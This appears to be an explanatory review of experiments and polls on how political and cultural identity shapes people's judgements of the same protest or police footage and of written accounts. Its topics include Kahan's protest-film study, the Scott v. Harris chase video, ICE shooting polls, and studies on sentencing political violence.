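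A juror could sincerely believe that anti-abortion protesters have the same rights as anyone else, watch the film carefully, and honestly report that the protesters were blocking the door. But if the same juror would have reported no blocking by protesters whose cause they preferred, the anti-abortion protesters have lost their case because of their opinions. Kahan and colleagues argue that people with unpopular views would then be disadvantaged in much the same way as under a government that openly enforced an orthodoxy.

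The researchers suspect that the problem extends well beyond protests. When a law burdens a disfavoured group, the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process often require courts to check whether its stated purpose, such as public health or national security, is genuine. A judge then has to decide whether the law serves that purpose. People with different outlooks disagree about this kind of question, because those who approve of what a law symbolizes more readily believe that it works.

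Some legal scholars dislike tests that weigh a constitutional right against a "compelling interest" such as public order, because they think a judge's ideology will decide which weighs more. They prefer rules that leave less to judgement, such as Ely's test of the government's reasons or the principle that the law should only prevent harm. Kahan and colleagues agree with the complaint but doubt that these rules are any better. The law in their experiment was a rule of the preferred kind, and jurors still disagreed along cultural lines over whether the protesters had broken it. Kahan and colleagues conclude that constitutional theorists have spent too much effort on what the rules should say and too little on whether people can apply them.

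The article opens with two remarks by Justice Antonin Scalia of the Supreme Court. Dissenting in a 1994 case over limits on anti-abortion protests outside a Florida clinic, he wrote that anyone familiar with ordinary labour picketing who watched the tape would be "aghast" at the restrictions the majority had allowed. In a later case about a police car chase, he wrote for the majority and was content to let the videotape "speak for itself". Kahan and colleagues don't think Scalia was unusual. They argue that people of any outlook will sometimes find that most others see what they see, and sometimes that most do not.

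They suggest several ways to reduce the effect, including affirming jurors' values, choosing juries more carefully, and relying on deliberation to bring jurors closer together. They also recommend "judicial aporia", by which Kahan means that judges should openly admit when a question is difficult instead of writing as if only one answer were reasonable.

The figures suggest that a jury's make-up could matter a great deal. Of twelve hierarchical communitarians, on average about five would see blocking if they thought the protest was at a clinic, and about nine if they thought it was at a recruitment centre. For twelve egalitarian individualists, the numbers would be about nine and five. But on a jury with three members from each of the four groups, about seven would see blocking in either case. A mixed jury would therefore start with a similar number of votes against either kind of protester,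 though from different people, and it might find it hard to agree.

This calculation uses only answers that people gave alone. Real jurors hear witnesses, listen to lawyers for both sides point out different parts of the same film, and then argue with one another. Any of these might shrink or widen the differences between groups. The experiment also does not show whether trained judges would respond as the public did. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues later studied that question in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, with a sample of 253 sitting judges.

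### How far the result can be trusted

The design divides participants into four groups and each group into two conditions, so a sample of 200, for example, would leave about 25 people in each of the eight combinations. With so few, one person's answer changes a group's percentage by 4 points, and a change between conditions would have to be about 25 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The changes of 35 and 31 points would meet that standard, but the two changes of 21 points would not.

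The contrast between opposed groups is more reliable than any single figure. Hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists moved in opposite directions by a combined 66 points, when chance would rarely produce more than about 36 in cells of that size. The other two groups moved apart by 42 points, only just above that threshold. The similar pattern on other questions is only some reassurance, because the same people answered all of them. Someone who thought the protesters were blocking the door would probably also think they were shouting at people.

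The experiment also used only one film. The researchers picked scenes that could belong to either protest, leaving out anything that clearly identified the cause. It also seems to have been unclear whether the crowd was blocking anyone, since a little under 60% of viewers said it was. Kunda's account predicts the largest differences between groups in cases like this. If the film had shown protesters with their arms linked across the entrance, or standing quietly across the street, the groups might well have agreed. The experiment therefore gives an idea of how large the effect can be when the evidence is unclear, but not of how often it decides real cases. Cases that reach a jury are probably less clear than most, because the parties tend to settle the clearer ones.

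Besides the protesters' cause, the two stories also differed in the building, which was a clinic in one and a recruitment centre in the other, and in the people trying to get in. A woman on her way to a medical appointment might seem more vulnerable than a student asking about joining the army. The overall averages were nearly equal, so viewers in general did not respond more strongly to one setting than to the other. But some groups may have felt more sympathy for the patients and others for the recruits. Egalitarian individualists might then have seen more blocking at the clinic because they were worried about the women rather than because they objected to the protesters' opinions.

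For Kahan's psychological theory, this may not matter much, since concern for patients or recruits could itself be part of a group's outlook. It matters more for the legal argument that jurors punish ideas they dislike. A cleaner experiment would keep the place the same and change only the cause, for example by describing a crowd outside a state legislature as either for or against abortion rights. The people trying to get in would then be the same in both versions.

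Viewers may also have relied on what they already knew. Anti-abortion activists blockaded clinics in the 1980s and 1990s, and a viewer who remembered this had a reason to expect blocking. Suppose the film was so unclear that it favored neither conclusion, which means it deserved a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 75% chance that such a crowd would block the door should still think so afterwards, even with no motive to reach that conclusion. Prior beliefs could explain the whole table only if hierarchical communitarians expected more obstruction from opponents of the military policy than from opponents of abortion. That is quite possible, and the experiment cannot rule it out.

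The groups may also have seen the same things and only described them differently, since "blocking" is partly a matter of opinion. A commenter on frontpage recalls a campus protest over the war in Gaza in which some protesters tried to stop people using a main path, though anyone could take a slightly longer route. The commenter says people agreed on these facts but disagreed, depending on which side they were on, about whether the protesters had "blocked" anyone. Whether protesters screamed in someone's face is less open to interpretation, and that question produced similar results, which suggests that different understandings of "blocked" were not the whole explanation.

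Participants also answered after watching the film, knowing the protesters' cause and the decision they had to make, whereas the football students had marked fouls while the film was running. A juror who wanted the police to win had a reason to say that the protesters had blocked the door, even if it had not looked that way. Kahan and colleagues describe the effect as unconscious, but questionnaire answers cannot show this. Protesters who lose because jurors dislike their cause suffer the same injustice whether the jurors saw the film differently or slanted their answers.

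It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment with the same film and the same two stories. FIRE called the study well constructed, but said that it should have a profound effect on free-speech law only if it proved sound and "duplicable". Later research has tested similar ideas with different materials. For example, *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* reports that Trump voters noticed more negative tactics and fewer positive ones than other people did in the same video montage of a protest. Reimer (2025) used written descriptions of protest actions, including protests for and against restricting abortion, and found that people did not consistently judge protesters of their own class, race or gender more leniently. Kahan and colleagues compared different groups, so this result does not contradict theirs.

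## Other studies in which people watched the same film

The protest experiment compared people who shared an outlook but were given different descriptions of the same film. Most other studies of this kind use a simpler design, in which everyone sees the same film with the same description and the researchers compare groups of viewers. This design, like that of the football study, makes it hard to separate loyalty from prior belief. But several of the studies use footage of real disputes, and one asks viewers about events that never happened.

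### The car chase in Scott v. Harris

Late one evening in March 2001, police near Atlanta caught Victor Harris driving 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Harris sped away when they tried to stop him, and they chased him for about nine miles, at times at more than 85 miles per hour. The chase ended when an officer, Timothy Scott, deliberately rammed Harris's car. The crash paralysed Harris from the neck down, and he sued Scott for using unreasonable force.

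The case reached the Supreme Court before any jury had heard it. American courts can decide a lawsuit without a trial only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The appeal court thought a jury could find for Harris, because the roads were mostly empty and he had stayed in control of his car. Eight justices disagreed after watching video from the police cars. Justice Scalia was content to let the video "speak for itself", and the Court put it on its website. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the video supported the lower courts.

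In the autumn of 2007, Kahan and colleagues took up the Court's invitation by showing the video to about 1,350 American adults. Participants first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including that Scott knew he might kill Harris. They then watched about six minutes of film and answered questions as if they were jurors.

Most viewers agreed with the Court. About 75% thought the danger from Harris's driving justified ramming him, and 74% thought he was more to blame than the police, while 8% blamed the police more. But about 45% said the chase was not worth the danger to the public and the police should have tried to arrest him later.

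The table shows how strongly some of the groups agreed with three statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The midpoint is 3.5.

| Group | Harris put the public at great risk of death | The chase was not worth the danger | Ramming him was justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.03 | 3.04 | 4.55 |
| Black | 4.42 | 3.87 | 3.51 |
| Republican | 5.14 | 2.70 | 4.82 |
| Democrat | 4.85 | 3.55 | 4.07 |
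| Hierarchical | 5.05 | 2.84 | 4.73 |
| Egalitarian | 4.90 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| Individualist | 5.02 | 2.96 | 4.65 |
| Communitarian | 4.94 | 3.38 | 4.23 |

On average, every group agreed that Harris had endangered the public and that Scott was justified in ramming him, although Black viewers only just agreed about the ramming. Kahan and colleagues call this pattern "constrained dissensus". Hierarchical and egalitarian viewers hardly differed over the danger, but differed by 0.68 points over whether the chase was worth it. Kunda's account predicts something like this, because the film leaves little doubt that Harris drove dangerously and much more doubt about whether the police should have let him go. But whether the chase was worth it is also partly a question of values, because two people who agree on the risk can disagree about how much risk is worth taking to catch a speeding driver.

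Dissent was more common among Black viewers, Democrats, liberals, egalitarians, people on low incomes and people from the Northeast. When the researchers considered all these characteristics together, race made the most difference. Hierarchy also had a clear effect on every question except the one about danger to the public, but the researchers could not distinguish any effect of individualism from chance.

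They then used their statistical model to predict how imaginary jurors would answer. One was "Ron", a rich, conservative white man from Arizona with a strongly hierarchical and individualistic outlook. The model predicted that 87% of people like him would think the ramming was justified. It predicted that 65% of people like "Linda", a Black liberal Democrat from Pennsylvania with the opposite outlook, would think it was unjustified.

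The division between these jurors is sharper than usual because the researchers gave each of them a set of characteristics that all push answers in the same direction. Across the sample, these characteristics accounted for 4% to 14% of the variation in answers, depending on the question. The estimate for Black viewers is also imprecise, because only about 80 people, or 6% of the sample, were Black.

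The survey is good evidence against the Court's claim that no reasonable juror could side with Harris. About a quarter of viewers thought the ramming was unjustified, and they tended to belong to particular groups. Kahan and colleagues thought the Court could perhaps have defended its decision on other grounds, such as the need for consistent verdicts, but they objected to its calling the minority's view of the facts unreasonable.

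The survey is much weaker evidence for identity protection because the researchers did not vary anything. They expected Black viewers to be more critical of the police partly because Black Americans are more likely to have had bad experiences with them. Viewers with such experiences may have relied on what they already believed about how officers behave, rather than protecting their group identity.

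Stevens had offered an explanation unrelated to group loyalty, suggesting that his younger colleagues would have found the chase less alarming if they had learned to drive when most fast driving was on two-lane roads. The survey did not support this explanation. Viewers over 53 thought Harris's driving about as dangerous as viewers under 37 did, though they were more likely to say the chase was not worth the risk.

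### Remembering things that were not in the film

*How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* reports research by the psychologists Eden Hennessey, Matthew Feinberg and Anne Wilson. They asked viewers questions that had correct answers, whereas nobody can say for certain who was to blame in the car chase. Their film was an 87-second montage of crowds marching, chanting and holding signs at the Women's March in Washington, a peaceful protest held on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump became president.

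Viewers said how many times they had seen each of fifteen things. Four, including American flags, were in the film. Nine others, such as fights, were not in the film and would mostly have reflected badly on the marchers. The remaining two, pets and signs with cartoons, were harmless and also not in the film. These two were a check on carelessness, because people who were guessing should have reported pets as readily as fights.

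The 351 viewers came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers compared the 109 who had supported Trump in the 2016 election with the other 242, most of whom had preferred Hillary Clinton. The table shows the percentage of each group who reported seeing something at least once when it was not in the film.

| Reported event | Trump supporters | Others |
|---|---|---|
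| Burning things | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Breaking windows | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Fights or brawls | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| Exposed breasts | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Misspelled signs | 36.7% | 20.3% |
| People wearing masks | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Pets or animals | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| Signs with cartoons | 56.5% | 57.0% |

On average, Trump supporters reported 1.6 of the nine discreditable things and other viewers reported 0.9. The groups were equally likely to report the harmless things that were absent, so carelessness does not explain the difference. For masks and three other discreditable things, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

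Only a minority of each group reported violence, and about 86% of Trump supporters correctly said they saw nobody breaking windows. Both groups also remembered the film poorly. It showed more than 100 of the pink hats that many marchers wore, but Trump supporters estimated 17 on average and the others estimated 22.

People fill gaps in memory with what they expect, and Trump supporters had some reason to expect violence. On the day of the inauguration, rioters in Washington had smashed windows and set a limousine on fire. A viewer who remembered this could confuse the riot with the march without wanting the marchers to be violent. Such confusion doesn't easily explain the misspelled signs, where the difference was largest. The researchers acknowledge that some viewers may also have expressed their dislike of the march by reporting things they did not remember.

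The study used only one protest, which was left-wing. Hennessey and colleagues expect that liberals would misremember a conservative protest in the same way, but they did not test this. Their results therefore support only half of Kahan's prediction that every group is equally biased.

The researchers also suggest a feedback loop, in which opponents of a movement misremember its protests as violent and then oppose it more. Trump supporters did see the march as more extreme, and their support for the movement averaged 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.32 among the others. But in the researchers' model, false memories that made the march seem more extreme, and so reduced support for the movement, accounted for only about 0.04 of that 1.29-point gap. Most of the Trump supporters probably opposed the movement before they saw the film.

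### Police footage and where people look

Support for Trump is only an indirect measure of how someone feels about the people in a film. Researchers who study police footage often ask viewers directly how much they identify with the police, meaning how strongly they feel that officers share their background and values and would respect them. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2016) used this measure with 1,361 people from fifteen American cities. Each watched three real videos of officers trying to arrest someone. One man was rude and refused to cooperate, another was aggressive towards two officers, and the third was polite but confused.

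People who identified strongly with the police gave more favourable accounts of the officers in all three videos. They were less likely to say that an officer had displayed or used a weapon, or that the citizen had obeyed. They also thought the officers had been fairer and deserved punishment less. The analysis combined the factual questions into a single score, so it's hard to tell whether people disagreed as much about the weapon, which should be fairly easy to see, as about whether an officer's words were insulting.

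In *Justice is not blind*, Granot, Balcetis and colleagues (2014) examined whether where people look could explain why they judge the same film differently. Granot and Balcetis describe the three experiments in *More Than Meets the Eye* (HuffPost, 2014). In the first, participants watched dashboard-camera footage of a fight between an officer and a civilian while a hidden infrared device recorded where they looked. According to The New Republic, earlier viewers had found it unclear whether the officer was in the wrong.

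Among people who looked at the officer often, those who identified with the police punished him much less than those who did not. People who looked at him less often gave similar punishments whether or not they identified with the police. The groups disagreed most when both were watching the officer, so they did not disagree simply because one group was watching him and the other was watching the civilian.

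The first experiment did not show whether looking at the officer caused the disagreement or whether people with strong feelings about the police were more inclined to look at him. In the second, the researchers told participants whom to watch. Those told to watch the officer again disagreed according to how they felt about the police, but those told to watch the civilian did not.

The third experiment addressed a more serious problem: people who identify with the police also have different experiences of them than other people do. Participants took a fake personality test and were told they were "Blue" or "Green", but the researchers assigned the colours at random. They then watched surveillance footage of two students fighting, one in a blue shirt and one in a green shirt, and decided how severely a university should punish each of them. Among participants who often looked at the student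 in the other group's colour, those who felt more attached to their own group punished him more severely.

Participants could not have had prior beliefs about how Blues and Greens behave in fights, so this is some of the best evidence that loyalty alone can affect how people judge a film. But the researchers assigned only the colours, not how attached participants felt to them, and people who quickly become loyal to a meaningless group may be more punitive towards outsiders in general. The effect also appeared only among viewers who looked most at the other student.

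The experiment suggests that people favour their own side even when they wouldn't lose friends or work for being fair to the other side. This fits the idea that group membership motivates reasoning, but not Kahan's explanation that people reason this way to avoid such losses.

Later research on where people look has had mixed results. In two eye-tracking studies with 320 and 212 participants, people watched the same altercation twice. The researchers expected viewers whose eyes followed a similar path both times to be more divided over punishment, but found no such link. *Shielded perspectives* (2024), a review of this research, says that findings on whether group identity biases punishments of police are inconsistent, and proposes that differences in how people watch explain this. It is unclear whether anyone has directly replicated the 2014 experiments.

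How much someone identifies with the police can also change. Cárdenas, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that media depictions that made a civilian seem more threatening or physically closer were indirectly associated with greater identification with the police. So when researchers ask people in the same study how much they identify with the police and how they judge footage, part of that identification may come from news stories they have seen. Those stories would also influence what people expect an officer and a suspect to do.

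### Film compared with written testimony

Many supporters of police body cameras hope that film will settle disputes that testimony cannot. Disagreement among viewers of a film does not refute this hope, because people who only read about the incident might disagree even more. The *Yale Law Journal* article therefore included a second experiment comparing film with written accounts of the same arrest.

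The arrest took place in Louisiana in 2009, when a deputy stopped a motorist named Donel Stogner, tried to make him open his fist, and choked him to death in the struggle that followed. The 246 participants did not learn that Stogner had died. Some watched 49 seconds of dashboard-camera video that ended while he was still struggling. Others read opposing accounts by the officer and the citizen, a description by a neutral witness, or the officer's account alone.

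With all four kinds of evidence, people who identified strongly with the police judged the deputy more favourably. Identification affected judgements about as much among people who watched the film as among those who read the opposing accounts. On questions of fact, it mattered less for viewers than for people who read only the officer's account. It also mattered less for viewers than for people who read the neutral description when they judged the deputy's conduct as a whole, but not when they answered the factual questions.

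These comparisons are weak because only about 60 participants were given each kind of evidence. A study of that size can detect that attitudes towards the police matter, but it will often miss a difference in how much they matter from one kind of evidence to another. On questions of fact, the overall difference between the four kinds of evidence came close to statistical significance. Film may well reduce bias by a modest amount that this experiment was too small to detect. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* therefore concludes only that film is probably no worse than testimony, and that there is no strong evidence that it is better.

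In the experiment, people who identified strongly with the police were more confident in their verdict, and less willing to change their minds, after watching the video than after reading about the arrest. People who identified weakly with the police were no more confident after watching it. This could make a jury's discussions harder, even if the video did not move the jurors' initial views further apart.

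### The shooting of Renee Good

In January 2026, Jonathan Ross, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Good was in her car, and people disagreed over whether she had tried to run him over. Orth and Bialik (2026), in *More Americans view the ICE shooting in Minnesota as unjustified*, reported a poll from 9–12 January in which 69% of Americans said they had seen video of the shooting. Half thought the shooting was not justified, and 30% thought it was.

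In a second poll a week later, YouGov (2026) asked more detailed questions about what had happened. By then, 78% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans said they had seen video, but the two groups described the incident very differently.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Good's car made contact with an agent | 13% | 67% |
| She was trying to run over an agent | 3% | 53% |
| She threatened the agents | 3% | 61% |
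| An agent was injured | 4% | 54% |
| ICE acted unprofessionally | 90% | 17% |

The parties were 54 points apart on whether a car touched a man, which is as close to a plain fact as any question in these studies. They were 50 points apart on what Good intended, which requires more interpretation. This goes against the idea that groups differ less over plain facts, but even a plain fact can be hard to make out on film. People had also not all watched the same clips, and they had probably heard different commentary on them, so we cannot tell from the poll alone whether the parties saw the same thing and interpreted it differently.

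As an experiment within the poll, YouGov offered a randomly chosen half of the sample two short videos of the incident before asking about it, and 90% of that half agreed to watch. The table compares the people who watched with the half who were not offered the videos.

| Answer | Group | Not offered the videos | Shown the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good did not follow orders | Democrats | 27% | 47% |
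| Good did not follow orders | Independents | 45% | 65% |
| She did not threaten agents | Republicans | 9% | 24% |
| She did not threaten agents | Independents | 46% | 60% |
| She was not trying to run over the agent | Republicans | 14% | 23% |
| She was not trying to run over the agent | Independents | 49% | 61% |
| The shooting was not justified | Republicans | 16% | 24% |
| The shooting was not justified | Independents | 53% | 64% |

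YouGov chose at random whom to offer the videos, but people could refuse to watch. The 11% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans who refused are missing from the group shown the videos, while the comparison group still includes people who would have refused. If the Democrats who refused were especially reluctant to criticise Good, for example, the remaining Democrats would have looked more critical of her than those in the comparison group even if the videos had no effect.

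To reduce this problem, YouGov also did a separate analysis of people who had already seen video of the incident, 95% of whom agreed to watch again. Among Democrats in this group, 32% of those not offered the videos and 44% of those who watched them said that Good had not followed orders, so the effect fell from 20 points to 12. Among Republicans, the effect on whether the shooting was justified rose from 8 points to 13, because only 11% of those not offered the videos called it unjustified. This only partly solves the problem, because 5% still refused and people who had already seen the footage may differ from those who had not.

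Refusals cannot explain the whole effect, though. Even if none of the Democrats who refused would have said that Good disobeyed orders, about 42% of all the Democrats who received the offer would have said it, 15 points more than in the other half of the sample. Under the same assumption, Republicans who received the offer were only 6 points more likely to call the shooting unjustified. That difference could easily be chance if each half had about 250 Republicans.

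Both parties moved towards accepting facts that were unwelcome to their own side. More Democrats accepted that Good had disobeyed orders, and more Republicans accepted that she had not threatened anyone. A strong version of identity-protective cognition, in which people dismiss any evidence that conflicts with their side's view, does not predict this, but Kunda's version does because it allows that some evidence is too clear to dismiss.

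YouGov says that the videos slightly reduced the gaps between Democrats and Republicans, but Republicans did not move any closer to Independents. Before the videos, Independents were 37 points more likely than Republicans to call the shooting unjustified, and afterwards they were 40 points more likely. The footage shifted both groups by about the same amount. Two unbiased groups with different prior beliefs would show much the same pattern.

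This doesn't rule out bias, because most people had already seen footage and formed an opinion. The experiment measured the effect of another viewing after more than a week of argument, so it could not show how people first reacted. After watching, about three-quarters of Republicans still did not call the shooting unjustified. Some of them may have accepted that Good made no threat and still sided with the agent, since the videos added 15 points to the share who said she had not threatened anyone but only 8 to the share who called the shooting unjustified.

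## Studies in which the same act or evidence is described in words

Footage that fits two stories is hard to find, as Kahan and colleagues discovered when they looked for a film of a protest. A written description is much easier to adapt. Researchers can write one account of an event, change a few words so that the people in it belong to a different group or support a different cause, and randomly assign each participant to read one version. If readers judge the two versions differently, the changed words must be the reason.

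*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated fictitious studies of whether it deters murder. Each study had two versions with the same methods but opposite results. Both sides thought the research was better when the results agreed with them. In a 2003 experiment, Democrats and Republicans preferred a welfare policy when they read that most of their own party in Congress supported it, although the policy was the same in both versions.

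Written descriptions are easy to produce, so researchers can test dozens of acts on thousands of people, whereas the protest experiment depended on a single film. However, descriptions leave less room for disagreement about the facts. Viewers of the film disagreed over whether the crowd was blocking the door, but someone who reads that a protester punched a police officer has no reason to doubt it. Most of these studies therefore ask how acceptable an act is or how severely to punish it. Identity-protective cognition is a theory about factual beliefs, so the studies that test it most directly ask readers how violent a protest was or how good a piece of research is.

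### Who is protesting, and for what

Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025), in *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, first surveyed 143 people from Britain and the United States to find out which forms of protest people disagree about. Everyone thought that signing a petition was at least sometimes acceptable, while 42% said the same of occupying a building, 23% of disrupting traffic, and 2% of threatening to attack members of the public. The researchers chose 25 actions, most of them contested, because an action that everyone accepts or rejects cannot reveal a double standard.

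They then used a statistical model from educational testing, where it separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the pupil:

probability of answering "acceptable" = logistic(α × (θ + β))

Here θ is how accepting a person is of protest actions in general, β is how acceptable the action is, and α is how sharply the action divides accepting people from unaccepting ones. The logistic function turns the result into a probability. For example, an average person (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of accepting an action with β = 0, and a 78% chance if β = 1.28 and α = 1. A group has a double standard if its average θ changes with the identity or cause of the protesters while the list of actions stays the same. The researchers measured these changes in standard deviations.

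The researchers ran three experiments with 2,776 people in total, and published their predictions and methods beforehand. They expected people to be more lenient towards protesters of their own class, race or gender.

In the British experiment, 443 people read about a bill that would make it easier to fire workers. Half read that it would mostly affect people in working-class jobs, and half read that it would mostly affect professionals. Participants said they would be more outraged by a bill that affected people in jobs like theirs, and they identified much more with those people. But they were no more willing to accept protest actions by their own class. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations and was unlikely to be larger than 0.20 in either direction.

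The second experiment, in January 2021, had 800 Black and 800 white American participants. They read about mostly Black or mostly white protesters who either wanted to "defund" the police by moving money to other services or opposed this. People favoured protesters of their own race by only 0.01 standard deviations, and even those who identified strongly with their race showed no clear favouritism. Liberals were more accepting of the same actions when the protesters wanted to defund the police. Conservatives rejected the actions about equally for either cause, but they made up only 16% of the sample.

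Reimer and colleagues corrected this imbalance in the third experiment, which had similar numbers of liberals and conservatives. They ran it in June 2022, when many Americans expected the Supreme Court to end the constitutional right to abortion. The protesters either supported or opposed restrictions on abortion. Liberals were 0.90 standard deviations more accepting when the protesters opposed restrictions, and conservatives were 0.24 more accepting when the protesters supported them. Women were slightly more accepting of protests against restrictions than expected from the other comparisons, by 0.14 standard deviations.

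People showed little favouritism towards those who shared their class, race or gender, and much more towards those who shared their politics, which supports Kahan's decision to sort people by outlook. But the size of the favouritism differed from what he would expect. In the film experiment, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists changed their answers by similar amounts when the cause changed, while in the abortion experiment liberals changed theirs nearly four times as much as conservatives. Reimer and colleagues suggest that conservatives may dislike disruptive protest because it threatens social order, even when they agree with the protesters.

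These double standards may not be a bias. Someone can consistently believe that blocking a road is justified to prevent a grave injustice but not for a trivial or harmful purpose, and so accept more disruption for causes they support without getting any fact wrong. The police experiment gives some evidence against this explanation, because people who supported the protesters' cause were not reliably more accepting of their actions than opponents were. But the estimate was imprecise, and a moderate effect is still possible.

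*Protests and persuasion*, another survey experiment on nonviolent tactics, also found that partisanship matters. Americans generally disapproved of the tactics it covered, though they disapproved of some more than others. Approval divided sharply along party lines once the researchers took account of both the activists' and the respondents' partisanship.

### How violent the protest seems

How violent a protest was is closer to a question of fact than whether an action is acceptable, which is a question of values. In *Allies or Agitators?*, Radnitz and Hsiao (2020) randomly varied who was protesting and what tactics they used, in experiments on two samples of online workers. Republicans thought a protest was more violent when they disliked the group that was protesting, even after the researchers accounted for the tactics, but Democrats did not. In the abortion experiment, by contrast, liberals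 had the stronger double standard.

The effect was strongest for the tactics that sounded least disruptive. This may be because a short account of a quiet protest leaves readers to imagine most of the scene, and they may imagine a crowd they dislike as more threatening. An account of people throwing stones leaves less to imagine, so under Kunda's theory the effect should also be weaker there.

Manekin and Mitts (2022) tested whether people see protesters from ethnic minorities as more violent than protesters from the majority who do the same things. They ran two experiments in the United States and Israel. Every sample had more than 3,000 people except one, which had more than 2,200. Participants read a description of a protest, then rated from 0 to 10 how violent it was and how much it required police action. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in the first experiment when the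 description said the protesters belonged to a minority.

| Protesters | Perceived violence | Need for police action |
|---|---|---|
| Black (United States) | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| Of Ethiopian background (Israel) | +0.43 | +0.18 |
| Arab (Israel) | +0.62 | +0.96 |

The standard errors, which measure uncertainty due to chance, were between 0.11 and 0.13, so the American effects are only about twice that size and barely meet the usual standard for statistical significance. In the second experiment, readers rated Black Americans protesting against racism 0.35 points more violent than white Americans protesting for the same goal, and 0.43 points more in need of policing.

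Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum (2023), in *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022*, reanalysed the original data and reproduced the main experimental results exactly. They then tested whether the results depended on how Manekin and Mitts had weighted the samples. Weighting counts answers from under-represented groups more heavily, so that a sample resembles the population. Manekin and Mitts had weighted their first experiment only by ethnicity, and had not weighted their second. In Israel they had also reduced the weight of Arab respondents, who were already under-represented, at 17% of the sample but more than 20% of the population.

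Without any weights, the American effects in the first experiment were about half as large and no longer statistically significant, while the Israeli effects remained. Dollbaum and colleagues then weighted both experiments by age, gender, ethnicity and education. The results still pointed in the same direction, but some became weaker. In Israel, the effect of Ethiopian background on the need for police action fell from 0.18 to 0.10, and the effect of Arab identity on how much violence participants recalled from the description fell from 0.47 to 0.15. The other two effects for Arab protesters remained. Across the two American experiments, three of the six results were statistically significant, down from five.

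These studies give good evidence of a bias against Arab protesters in Israel, and weaker evidence of a small bias against Black protesters in the United States. Neither result is clear evidence of identity protection, because the figures compare kinds of protester across the whole sample. A widely shared stereotype could produce the same figures even if readers had no wish to defend their own group.

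The political scientists Edwards and Arnon found a different result in experiments in Israel and the United States. A protest seemed more violent mainly when the description included a threat of harm. Participants did not see protesters from other social groups as more violent, but were more in favour of repressing them. If that is right, people can agree about what protesters did and still treat them unequally, which identity-protective cognition does not explain.

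Ratings of violence are also hard to interpret because people use the word differently. Good Authority's *Democrats and Republicans disagree on what political violence even is* reports a survey in which Republicans were 13 points less likely than Democrats to call detaining people for political reasons political violence, although a clear majority of Republicans did so. Two readers can therefore agree on what happened and still rate its violence differently.

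### How severely to punish political violence

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by asking people to choose a criminal sentence. In *When Push Comes to Shove*, Phillips, Munis and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to imagine that a protest in their state's capital had turned violent and police had arrested several people. They used conjoint experiments, in which participants judge several fictional people with randomly chosen characteristics so that researchers can estimate the effect of each characteristic separately.

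The twelve possible offences covered three levels of severity for each of four targets: a small business, a government building, a counter-protester and a police officer. The offences against a police officer, for example, were threatening the officer, punching them and using a weapon to injure them severely. The descriptions also gave the offender's party, race, gender, age, occupation and family situation.

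In one experiment, 3,402 people each sentenced five offenders. They chose jail 76% of the time. A few very long sentences raised the average to 2.1 years, while the median was about four months. The table shows how much the main characteristics changed the average sentence.

| Comparison | Difference in average sentence |
|---|---|
| Most severe offences rather than least severe | More than 3 years |
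| Police officer as target rather than counter-protester or small business | Almost 1 year |
| Government building as target rather than counter-protester or small business | 6 months |
| Offender from the opposing party rather than the participant's own | About 4 months |

Participants were also 2.4 percentage points more likely to send an offender from the opposing party to jail. In the other experiment, 3,065 people compared pairs of offenders and had to release one from each pair. They were 6 points more likely to release someone from their own party. Democrats and Republicans ranked the offences in much the same order, though Republicans gave about eight months more for punching a police officer.

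Phillips and colleagues conclude that the act mattered much more than the offender's identity. Their figures support this, but the comparison depends on which offences they included. The acts ranged from graffiti to severe injury with a weapon, which almost anyone would punish differently. If every offence had been a punch, the act would have mattered much less, and the effect of party might have been the same. The fairer test of bias is whether people give different sentences for the same offence when the offender's identity changes. They did, by about four months, or roughly a sixth of the average sentence, which would be a serious problem in a real court.

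The bias was greater among people who felt much more warmly towards their own party than towards the other. People who liked both parties equally did not favour their own side's offenders. This fits the idea that loyalty causes the bias, but the researchers did not change how anyone felt about the parties, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Participants also judged whether each offender had probably acted for a good cause, and they favoured their own party more strongly here than in sentencing. However, people who thought better of an offender's motives gave only slightly shorter sentences.

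The design may understate the effect of identity because it left out what the protest was about. In the experiments by Reimer and colleagues, the protesters' cause made much more difference than their class, race or gender, and a shared cause might also lead people to excuse violence. People may also respond more to an offender's race, class and gender when they see the person than when they read a description, Phillips told PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Voters from both parties largely agree on how to punish acts*).

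Other studies disagree about how much party matters. *Mind the gap*, a survey experiment about violence at a political rally, varied the parties of the attacker and the victim and how severe the provocation was. Democrats and Republicans were about equally biased. Strong partisans were nearly three times as likely to justify violence against the other party as violence against their own. By contrast, researchers writing for the Electoral Integrity Project report initial findings that people judge threats and violence similarly whichever party is the target.

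These results may be less contradictory than they seem. A three-to-one ratio can describe a small difference if few people justify violence at all, since 6% is three times 2%. The scenarios also differed, and provocation gives people something to argue about, unlike a bare statement that someone burned down a shop.

### The average across 51 experiments

The results of individual experiments like these depend heavily on the issue and the wording, so combining many of them statistically gives a better estimate of the usual size of partisan bias. Ditto and colleagues did this in a meta-analysis. They began with a survey of 951 visitors to a research website, in which Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the opposite.

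Their searches found more than 1,500 articles, books and dissertations, of which 48 articles met their criteria. The studies had to:

- show people nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics,
- measure whether participants were on the left or the right,
- ask people to judge the information itself, and
- use American participants.

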